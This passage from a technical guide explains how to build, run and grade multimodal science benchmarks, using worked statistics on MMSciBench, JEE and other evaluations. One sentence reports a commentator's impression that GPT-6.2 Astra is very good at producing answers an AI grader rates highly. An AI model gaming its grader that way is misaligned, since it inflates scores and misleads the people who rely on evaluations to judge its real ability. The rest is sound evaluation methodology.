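A stronger design asks the same question about two different pictures. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, one item shows labelled points on a grid and asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. The lowest point is at (−1, −1) in one picture and (6, −1) in the other, so the answers are −1 and 6. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the picture and always gives the same answer to the same text will score zero, without a correction for chance. MMSciBench's sine-graph item and its upside-down version would make such a pair, which would require one extra drawing.

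### Figures that a question doesn't need

Real exams include many figures that candidates don't need. A drawing of a block on a table, for example, helps a nervous student picture the problem. Removing every such question would leave a set that no longer resembles the exam. Lee and colleagues examined the 60 questions that GPT-5-mini answered correctly without the picture and found several ordinary reasons for its success. In some questions, the text already gave the important conditions, or subject knowledge was enough to rule out the other options. In others, a standard type of diagram was easy to reconstruct, or the symbols in the text determined the whole calculation, as in the cannon question.

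The objection holds for a benchmark meant to estimate a model's exam mark, but not for one meant to measure how well the model uses pictures, which is the stated aim of most multimodal benchmarks. Deleting items also has a drawback, since a filter based on what models can answer tends to remove easy questions and ones that models guessed correctly, along with the faulty ones.

Labelling the questions that don't need the picture is better than deleting them, because the builder can then report accuracy separately for the two groups. On VMMU, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.62% on the questions that need the picture and 97.57% on those that don't. Its overall score of 86.33% is close to the lower figure only because few of the questions can be answered without the picture. If a third of the questions could be, the same model would score about 90% overall without being any better at reading pictures.

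## Running the models and grading their answers

A model's benchmark score can change by several points, and occasionally by thirty, when a tester rewords the prompt, allows more reasoning or grades the answers differently. A published score should therefore come with the settings that produced it.

| Setting | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full wording, including any request for step-by-step work | Some models reason at length only when asked |
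| Language | The language of the questions and of the requested answers | Most models have seen far more English than anything else |
| Reasoning budget | The effort level or the limit on output length | A tight limit can cut off a solution before the answer |
| Tools | Any access to code, web search or image cropping | Code prevents arithmetic slips, and search may turn up the answer key |
| Image resolution | The size sent, and any shrinking by the model's interface | Small labels can become unreadable |
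| Sampling | The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word | Answers can vary from run to run |
| Attempts | The number per item and the rule for combining them | Credit for any right answer gives a much higher score than credit for consistent ones |
| Test software | What the model keeps from one request to the next | A model may lose its earlier reasoning on tasks with many steps |

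Image resolution is easy to overlook. If an interface shrinks a scanned page from 3,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a subscript 18 pixels tall shrinks to 6, and the model may misread it. The risk of misreading is greatest in benchmarks that present whole questions as screenshots, because the question text shrinks along with the figure.

### Prompt and language on MMSciBench

Ye and colleagues ran their five VLMs on the whole benchmark with three prompts, always at temperature 0, where a model picks the most probable word each time. The plain prompt asked for an answer in Chinese. The other two asked for step-by-step work, one in Chinese and one in English. The questions were always in Chinese.

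| Model | Plain, Chinese | Step by step, Chinese | Step by step, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.77% | 63.61% | 62.25% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 56.11% | 50.07% | 52.79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.95% | 54.42% | 55.40% |
| GPT-4o | 50.94% | 50.85% | 52.86% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.19% | 33.24% | 38.00% |

Qwen2-VL ranks second with the plain prompt. When asked to reason step by step in Chinese, it scores six points lower and drops to fourth. It is still fourth when asked to reason in English, but gets only three fewer items right than GPT-4o. Llama gains two points when asked to reason step by step in Chinese and almost five more when asked to do so in English.

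Ye and colleagues suggest that models like Qwen2-VL already reason well without being prompted to. That would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it lowered the score by six points. The longer answers may have hit an output limit or created more chances for mistakes. Finding out would require reading the failed responses.

They also list o1 among the models that step-by-step prompting improved. Its score on the maths items with pictures rose from 67.40% to 68.05%, or three more correct answers out of 457. Step-by-step prompting probably does little for a reasoning model like o1.

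A tester can give every model the same prompt or give each model the prompt that suits it best. Under the second approach, Qwen2-VL returns to second place with 56.11% to Claude's 55.40%. Both approaches are defensible, but a tester who uses the second should choose each model's prompt on a separate set of items, because picking the highest of three scores on the test itself favors prompts that did well by chance.

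Language can also change a comparison between much stronger models. On the 2025 JEE questions, Mukherjee and Ghosh found that GPT-5 answered 7.0% of the question pairs correctly only in English and 3.6% only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.9% correctly only in English and 10.6% only in Hindi. Switching the test from English to Hindi would therefore move the gap between the two models by about seven points in Gemini's favour.

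### Reasoning budget, tools and test software

A recent example of a set-up effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It isn't a science benchmark, but the set-up can affect scores on any task with many steps. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

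ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two set-ups and gives results for the previous model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Cost | Adapted set-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
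| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More effort raised the score by 24 points in the standard set-up but made no difference to it in the adapted one. It also made the run cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), leads with 99.9%.

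Both figures are valid. The adapted set-up is probably closer to how a paying customer would use the model, but the standard one is better for comparisons because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The standard score also still has room to rise. It increased by 7.6 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the adapted score increased by 0.1.

Most science benchmarks ask one self-contained question at a time, so memory between requests doesn't affect scores. Effort level and access to tools can. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored six points higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools than without them. In Mukherjee and Ghosh's results, the label for GPT-5-mini includes its effort level, "Medium", but the label for GPT-5 has none, so readers can't tell from the results whether the two models ran at the same level.

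The effort setting can even determine which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's combined index. Mowshowitz points out that Fable leads only at its maximum setting; one level down, the leaders tie at 62. On the same index, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, a difference that a ranking by score alone would not show.

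### Several attempts at each item

When a model answers each item more than once, the tester needs a rule for turning the attempts into a mark. The usual notation is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model has made $n$ attempts at an item and $c$ of them are right, the estimate for that item is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no right answer. Suppose a model gets an item right on 3 of 10 attempts:

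| Rule | Credit for the item |
|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 30% |
| At least one of three right (pass@3) | 71% |
| At least two of three right | 18% |
| All three right | 0.8% |

Pass@$k$ suits programming, where a user can run the code and keep the version that works. When only the answer key can identify the right attempt, as in an exam, pass@3 measures what the model might achieve if it could always pick the best of its three attempts. Pass@$k$ also rewards guessing, since a random guesser on four-option questions has a pass@3 of 58% and a pass@5 of 76%.

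Mukherjee and Ghosh soundly use pass@1, averaged over ten runs, for their main results. Their pass@3 and pass@5 figures need more caution because they must come from different items or different sampling than the pass@1 figures. Qwen2.5 VL 7B rises from 10.6% with one attempt to 41.2% with three, but three attempts can at most triple a score, to 31.8%. All the pass@3 and pass@5 values are multiples of 1/34, so they apparently rest on 34 items. If so, GPT-5's 100% with three attempts would mean 34 out of 34.

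### Marking by rule

The simplest way to mark an answer is to check whether it matches the key exactly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) does this for short factual answers. Where exact matching doesn't work, it uses a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a model judge, or, for programming tasks, the results of running the code. Rule-based checks take almost no computation and give the same result every time.

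Rules for extracting answers work badly on free text. For example, a rule that takes the last capital letter between A and D as the model's choice will record C if a response to the prism item ends with a remark about the AC face, whatever answer the model gave. Testers usually try to prevent this by telling models to state the answer in a fixed format. However, none of the models that Ye and colleagues tested followed the format every time, and a strict rule would have marked some of them down for formatting errors rather than errors in physics.

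Numerical answers are also hard to grade. MMSciBench's item about patients' ages also requires the probability that a person has the disease, to four decimal places. The unrounded answer is 0.0014375, and the key gives 0.0014. An answer of 0.00144 is closer to the true value than the key is, but it fails both an exact match and a rule that allows a 1% difference. The builder has to set the tolerance for each item, or at least account for the key's rounding.

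### Marking with a model judge

A model judge can accept a correct answer written in different notation from the answer key. In one MMSciBench example, the key gives a range as $0 < t \le 3$ and Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer is $(0, 3]$. GPT-4o, the judge, correctly treats the two as the same.

Ye and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human ones on 180 responses. The verdicts matched on 175 of them, or 97.22%. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 94% to 99%.

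The true rate is probably towards the lower end, because the team had refined the judge's prompts by studying its mistakes on samples like this one. A prompt adjusted to fit certain responses will usually do a little worse on new ones. Keeping a second sample untouched until the prompt is final avoids this problem.

The 97% also combines multiple-choice items with open-ended ones, which are harder to grade. For a multiple-choice item, the judge only has to find the chosen letters and compare them with the key. If the sample had the same mix of formats as the benchmark, about 41 of the 180 responses were open-ended, and if all five errors were among those, the judge got 12% of them wrong. Ye and colleagues don't break the results down by format, but both of the failures they print are on open-ended items.

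In the first, the question asks for a vector of length $3\sqrt{2}$ parallel to $(1, -1)$. The key lists two solutions, $(3, -3)$ and $(-3, 3)$, and DeepSeekMath gave only the first. GPT-4o noted the missing solution but marked the answer correct because it was one of the two possibilities. The judge's instructions required every sub-question to be answered correctly but had no rule for a single question with two solutions. Adding a sentence to the prompt to cover this case might have prevented the error.

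The second failure is a mathematical error. The question asks for which values of $m$ a function always rises or always falls. The correct answer is $(-\infty, 0] \cup [1, \infty)$, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer was $(-\infty, -1] \cup \{0\} \cup [1, \infty)$. GPT-4o marked the two as equivalent, although $m = -0.5$ belongs only to the first. A program that compares sets would have caught this error. For answers that are formulas, sets or numbers, it makes sense to try such a program first and use the judge for the rest.

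### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Both of those failures passed a wrong answer. A judge can also fail a right one, and the two kinds of error pull the score in opposite directions. Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and $m$ the share of right answers that it fails. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its observed score $s$ consists of the right answers that survive plus the wrong answers that slip through:

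$$s = a(1 - m) + (1 - a)f$$

Solving for $a$ gives the corrected score:

$$a = \frac{s - f}{1 - m - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

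The direction of the bias depends on the model's true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones ($f = 0.3$, $m = 0.1$). This judge overstates any accuracy below 75%, which is $f/(f+m)$, and understates any above it, because a weak model produces many wrong answers to pass and a strong one many right answers to fail. It also shrinks every accuracy gap between models to 60% of its true size.

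Even a small $f$ matters when accuracy is very low. Llama scored 3.88% on MMSciBench's open-ended maths items, with 20 of 516 answers marked correct. If the judge passed 2% of wrong answers and made no other mistakes, about ten of those 20 answers would be wrong, and Llama's true accuracy would be 1.9%.

Comparing two models is harder, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. One model may write confident, well-organised solutions that make wrong answers look right, while another may give right answers in unusual forms that the judge fails to recognise. Mowshowitz's impression is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which would raise $f$ for that model.

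Suppose two models each answer 1,000 items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 650 | 700 |
| Right answers the judge fails ($m$) | 2%, or 13 | 8%, or 56 |
| Wrong answers the judge passes ($f$) | 10%, or 35 | 2%, or 6 |
| Observed score | 67.2% | 65.0% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Corrected with the average rates | 68.8% | 66.3% |

A's raw score is about two points higher than B's, although B is actually five points more accurate. The corrected accuracy is $(0.672 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.02 - 0.10) = 0.65$ for A and $(0.650 - 0.02)/(1 - 0.08 - 0.02) = 0.70$ for B. Correcting both scores with the average rates, 5% for $m$ and 6% for $f$, still wrongly ranks A first and slightly widens the gap.

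The shared correction halves the marking by hand. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using two judges and real answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
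|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Alternative method (PPI++) | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the results much worse. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the margins of error, from −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large, were too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from a model's accuracy on the responses that people have marked, then adjusts it for how much more or less often the judge passes the model's other responses than the marked ones. It ranked the models correctly, but the lead it found was about three times too large.

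The problem is the denominator, $1 - m - f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. For Gemma 3's biology answers it was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, so the formula magnified any small mistake in the error rates several times. For Qwen's answers it was 0.38 and 0.53. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, along with the difference between models, and making a weaker claim when either looks bad.

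GPT-4o did far better than this as a judge on MMSciBench. A judge that is wrong on 2.8% of a model's responses can shift that model's score by at most 2.8 points, and the gap between two models by at most 5.6. If that error rate held for every model, judging errors could not erase Gemini's 7.7-point lead over Qwen2-VL, but they could change the order of Qwen2-VL, Claude and GPT-4o, which are two to three points apart. Ye and colleagues don't give a separate agreement figure for each model, and GPT-4o was also marking its own answers.

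To find the judge's error rates, a person marks a sample of each model's responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should contain plenty of both right and wrong answers, because each kind is used to estimate only one of the two rates. If the judge marks 10 of 100 wrong answers as correct, the true $f$ could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. That range alone would put model A's corrected score between 62% and 67%.

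### Comparing judges and trained verifiers

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of prompt. In the video tests by Piercy and colleagues, switching between two judges changed one open-ended score by nine points. A benchmark builder can use a general-purpose model as the judge, or a verifier, which is a model trained to compare answers with a key.

*VerifyBench* (2025) compares trained verifiers with general models across several subjects. The trained verifiers were more accurate, especially on structured tasks, but had trouble with answers in unfamiliar forms. General models passed more of the right answers (higher recall), but their looser standards led to other misjudgements. Trained verifiers therefore tend to have a higher $m$ and general models a higher $f$. Neither has a clear advantage for school science, where a right answer can take many forms but a nearly right one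 is still wrong.

Older general models could be poor at this job. *CompassVerifier* (2025) tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 on VerifierBench, a set of responses that the judge must mark right or wrong. Their average accuracy ranged from 57% to 67%. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, reached 77.9% on science but only 57.0% on maths, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Current models are much stronger, so these results are a poor guide to how a judge would perform in late 2026, but they are a good reason not to choose a small, old model to save money.

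More recent results are better. *Rubricon* (2026) compared four judge models' verdicts with experts' on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a marking criterion. GPT-5 mini agreed best with the experts. The judges generally agreed better with the experts when given the paper's own judging prompt than when given the one that came with the data, so an agreement figure applies only to a particular combination of judge and prompt.

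GPT-5 mini was also very consistent, with eight repeated runs agreeing on 97.2% of the criteria. This figure measures the judge's agreement with itself, so a judge that made the same mistakes in every run would score 100%. The MMSciBench judge's similar figure, 97.22%, measures agreement with people.

A second judge from another company is an inexpensive extra check. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* re-marks some of its responses with two more judges of different families and sizes. It also gives the judge only the question, the key and the final answer, without the model's reasoning, so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't affect the mark. People can then concentrate on the responses where the judges disagree, but they should also mark a random sample of the rest, because judges can make the same mistake. In Fiedler's biology test, for instance, two judges from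 different companies both underrated Gemma 3, even though one of them was a Gemma model.

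## Calculating the uncertainty of a score

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.77% on MMSciBench, but on another 4,482 similar questions it would probably have scored slightly higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate it for language models, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 correct or extend its methods.

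### A benchmark as a sample of questions

Miller assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that without this assumption, the gap between two models' scores on a given set of questions is a fixed number and there is nothing to test.

*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for benchmark accuracy are narrower because they only account for variation in a model's answers between runs. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

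Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the benchmark's own questions matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Readers of a science benchmark, however, usually want to know a model's generalized accuracy.

No science benchmark is a truly random sample, though. Ye and colleagues kept only questions that teachers had rated as hard. For MME-SCI, Ruan and colleagues had three top-scoring students work through mock exams and kept the questions the students got wrong or found confusing. The standard error therefore estimates how much a score would vary with other questions selected the same way, which are a much narrower group than high-school science questions in general. It also doesn't account for errors in the answer key, contamination or the effect of a different prompt.

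### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering a randomly drawn item correctly. Its mark is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the average mark is $p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent marks add up, so the total of $n$ marks has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get the accuracy divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

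$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice, the observed accuracy replaces $p$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the observed accuracy, and about 95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the true accuracy.

For Gemini's score of 63.77% on 4,482 items, the standard error is 0.72 points and the interval extends 1.4 points either way. Its score of 33.70% on the 457 maths items with pictures is much less certain, with an interval that extends 4.3 points either way, from 29.4% to 38.0%. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the interval requires four times as many items.

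### Comparing two models on the same items

Qwen2-VL came second on MMSciBench with 56.11% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third with 53.95%. If their results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{0.74^2 + 0.74^2} \approx 1.05 \text{ points}$$

The gap of 2.16 points would then have an interval of 0.1 to 4.2 points, which only just excludes zero.

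But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to find the same questions hard. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores, which leaves the gap largely unchanged. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at each item in turn. The totals don't show how often the two models were right on the same items, so the counts below are invented to match their scores:

| | Claude right | Claude wrong | Total |
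|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL right | 1,915 | 600 | 2,515 |
| Qwen2-VL wrong | 503 | 1,464 | 1,967 |
| Total | 2,418 | 2,064 | 4,482 |

McNemar's test uses only the 1,103 items on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss, and Qwen2-VL would win about 551 of them, give or take 17. It wins 600, which is 2.9 standard deviations more. With $b$ wins for one model and $c$ for the other, the test statistic is

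$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{97^2}{1103} = 8.5$$

If the models were equally good, a value this large would occur about 0.35% of the time, compared with 4% for the unpaired test. The interval for the gap narrows to 0.7 to 3.6 points.

Pairing helps because the models in this table disagree on only 25% of the items. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 50%, and the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one. Real models usually agree more often than they would if their successes were unrelated. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. The factor for the invented table is 2.0.

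Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This rule of thumb gives an estimate when only total scores are available. For Qwen2-VL and Claude, the estimate is 0.74 points, the same as in the invented table. Wang's evidence comes largely from coding and maths tests, so the rule is less certain for questions with pictures.

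A result close to the 5% significance threshold shouldn't be given much weight. Kotawala describes a 0.46-point gap on HellaSwag (10,042 items) that is significant by one version of McNemar's test ($p = 0.049$) but not by another ($p = 0.054$).

### Small topics and small benchmarks

OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered only 5 (15%) of MME-SCI's 33 questions on magnetic fields. Thirty-three questions are too few to show that this is a vulnerability of the model, which is how Ruan and colleagues present it.

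The usual formula gives an interval of 3% to 27%, but it works badly for small sets and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets every item right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks in reply to Miller and others who recommend it. With 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with smaller sets.

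One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval. With observed accuracy $a$ and $z = 1.96$, it runs between

$$\frac{a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 5 right answers out of 33, the Wilson interval is about 7% to 31%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely is almost the same. For 20 right out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%, while the usual formula gives exactly 100%.

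o4-mini scored 26.36% on physics as a whole, which is inside the range for magnetic fields. A model with this accuracy on every physics topic would get 5 or fewer of 33 questions right about 10% of the time. The magnetic-field result may reflect a real weakness, but the data are also consistent with chance.

Most of MME-SCI's topics are even smaller. The benchmark has 1,019 items across 63 topics, an average of about 16 per topic. If a model gets 8 of 16 right, the interval for its score is 28% to 72%.

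### Comparing many topics or models at once

Magnetic fields also stood out from a list of 22 physics topics. If each topic had a 10% chance of scoring this low by luck, about two of them would. Ruan and colleagues chart only the two best and two worst topics in each subject, where luck is likely to have played the largest part.

Comparing two models topic by topic can also produce false alarms. If the models are equally good and each of 63 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three topics will show a "significant" difference on average, and the chance of at least one is 96%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 63 topics, a difference would need a $p$-value below 0.0008 to count as significant.

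*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports 720 McNemar tests of whether a persona's sex, ethnicity or migrant type affected language models' accuracy in 18 subjects. Five differences were significant before the correction, and only two were significant after it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Only 15 or 16 of the 66 pairs of models differ significantly after correction. Most of these pairs consist of one model near the top and one near the bottom. All twelve models gave the same answer to 148 questions, so more than a third of the test did not help distinguish them.

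The correction makes real differences harder to find, so it is better to choose a few topics in advance or to merge small ones. Another option is not to rank models by topic. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages with about 26 items in each, gives no rankings by language. *PolyRoute* calculates that two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would need a gap of 34 points for the test to detect it reliably at a 1% threshold.

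### Items that share a figure or a stem

The formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent. But exams often include several questions about the same circuit diagram, and a model that misreads the diagram may get them all wrong. Such questions form a cluster, which provides less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

Miller's adjustment adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

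$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(m_{ic}-a)(m_{jc}-a)}$$

Here $m_{ic}$ is the mark on item $i$ of cluster $c$. The product is positive when a model gets both items right or both wrong, so consistent results within clusters widen the interval. The adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, a set of maths problems that each appear in ten languages. The same method applies to paired comparisons, using the differences between two models' marks.

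A builder who is still planning a benchmark can use the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (g-1)\rho$$

If each cluster has $g$ items and marks in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the design effect is $1 + (g - 1)\rho$. With five questions per figure and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 2.2, so 1,000 items give about as precise a score as 455 independent ones.

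The JEE benchmark is a real example, because the English and Hindi versions of each question form a cluster of two. GPT-5 scored 79.5% on the roughly 190 items from 2025, and its results in the two languages differed on 10.6% of the questions. That implies a $\rho$ of about 0.68, which widens the interval from 5.7 to 7.4 points either way.

Generating questions from templates can make a score much more uncertain. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a templated benchmark. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably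 how much templates vary. Estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions raised it to at least 93%.

Clusters need to be chosen with care because the choice can change whether a benchmark seems large enough to distinguish two models. Kotawala tested whether MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions were enough to detect, at least 80% of the time, gaps as large as the nine observed between neighbouring models in the top ten. There were too few questions for four of the gaps, or for six when the questions were clustered by subject. But clustering by subject treats the 14 subjects as a random sample of possible subjects. Qiu shows that the design effect will fit any grouping that explains differences in scores, including subjects and difficulty levels that the builder deliberately fixed. If a new version of the benchmark would have the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the lower count of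 four is probably the better one.

### Variation between repeated runs

A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. With one run per question, the standard error already includes this variation, along with the variation from drawing different questions. Averaging several runs per question reduces only the variation between runs.

Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The variance of a single mark is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from differences between runs. With $K$ runs per item, the variance is

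$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}$$

Running the benchmark four times and averaging the results halves the variance of the score, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The tester should average the runs for each item, then calculate the standard error from those averages, because ten runs of 1,000 items don't provide 10,000 independent items.

Running a model at temperature 0, as Ye and colleagues did, makes its answers more repeatable but may not make the score more precise. In Miller's example, the model would always get a question right if its chance of success had been above one half, and always get it wrong otherwise. Each question's score would then be fixed at 1 or 0, with a variance of 1/4 between questions. This equals the total variance before the change, but averaging repeated answers to each question could no longer reduce it.

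Averaging is most useful in paired comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Method | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 2–4 points |

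Some researchers base their margin of error only on the spread of scores across runs. Wang considers this a mistake for most benchmarks because it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. A model that gave the same answers on every run would have a margin of zero, even on a test of ten questions.

### How many items a 2-point difference requires

Before writing any questions, a builder can work out how many are needed to detect a given gap. The usual targets are a 5% chance of a false alarm when two models are equally good and an 80% chance of finding the gap when it is real. For a paired test with one run per item, the number is

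$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap and $d$ is the share of items on which exactly one of the models is right. The 1.96 comes from the 5% target and the 0.84 from the 80% target.

| Items on which the models disagree | Items needed for a 2-point gap | Smallest gap detectable with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 1,950 | 2.8 points |
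| 25% | 4,900 | 4.4 points |
| 50% | 9,800 | 6.2 points |

Two versions of the same model may disagree on only a few items, so a small benchmark can distinguish them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) similarly notes that on a 200-item test, a 3.0-point gain between systems that seldom disagree can be better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between systems that often disagree.

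Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a 3-point gap and no variation between runs. For a 2-point gap, the same example requires about 2,200 questions. Adding the run-to-run variation from his other example raises this to about 8,700 with one run per question, or about 2,800 with ten runs averaged per question. Clustered questions increase the number further, because the builder has to multiply it by the design effect.

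Standard calculators can lead users to underestimate how many items they need. For two models that score 65% and 60% and whose marks have a correlation of 0.3, a paired test needs 1,028 items. Kotawala found that with three of five common tools and formulas, users get 515 if they multiply the answer for unpaired samples by $1 - 0.3$.

A test that finds no significant gap doesn't show that two models are equally good, because the benchmark may be too small to detect a gap. Showing that they are within 2 points of each other requires an equivalence test, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against using the sample size needed to detect a difference as if it were the size needed to show equivalence, or vice versa.

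When two models disagree on 25% of items, a benchmark needs 4,900 items to reliably detect a 2-point gap between them. MMSciBench has slightly too few, at 4,482. Its 457 maths items with pictures are only enough to reliably detect gaps of about 6.5 points or more, and detecting a 2-point gap would take nearly eleven times as many.

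## Comparing models by a single accuracy figure

More items would make MMSciBench's scores more precise, but the scores would still depend on its question mix, the proportions of subjects, formats and picture items that make up the benchmark. A headline accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on different groups of items, and each group's weight is its share of the total:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,a_g$$

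Here $n_g$ is the number of items in group $g$, $a_g$ is the accuracy on them, and $N$ is the size of the whole benchmark.

MMSciBench is 74% text-only items and 26% items with pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 73.21% on the text-only items and 36.93% on the picture items, so its overall score is about 63.8% (0.74 × 73.21 + 0.26 × 36.93). The weights depend on which questions the teachers had and which ones passed Ye and colleagues' filters. Half of the questions that passed were text-only multiple-choice physics. If text-only and picture items counted equally, the same answers would give Gemini 55.07%.

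### Reweighting MMSciBench

Changing the weights lowers every model's score, and it can also change their order:

| Weighting | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 63.8% | 56.1% | 54.0% | 50.9% | 31.2% |
| Text-only and picture items equal | 55.1% | 48.1% | 46.5% | 43.2% | 25.8% |
| Four subject-and-picture groups equal | 54.2% | 43.6% | 43.0% | 40.2% | 22.6% |
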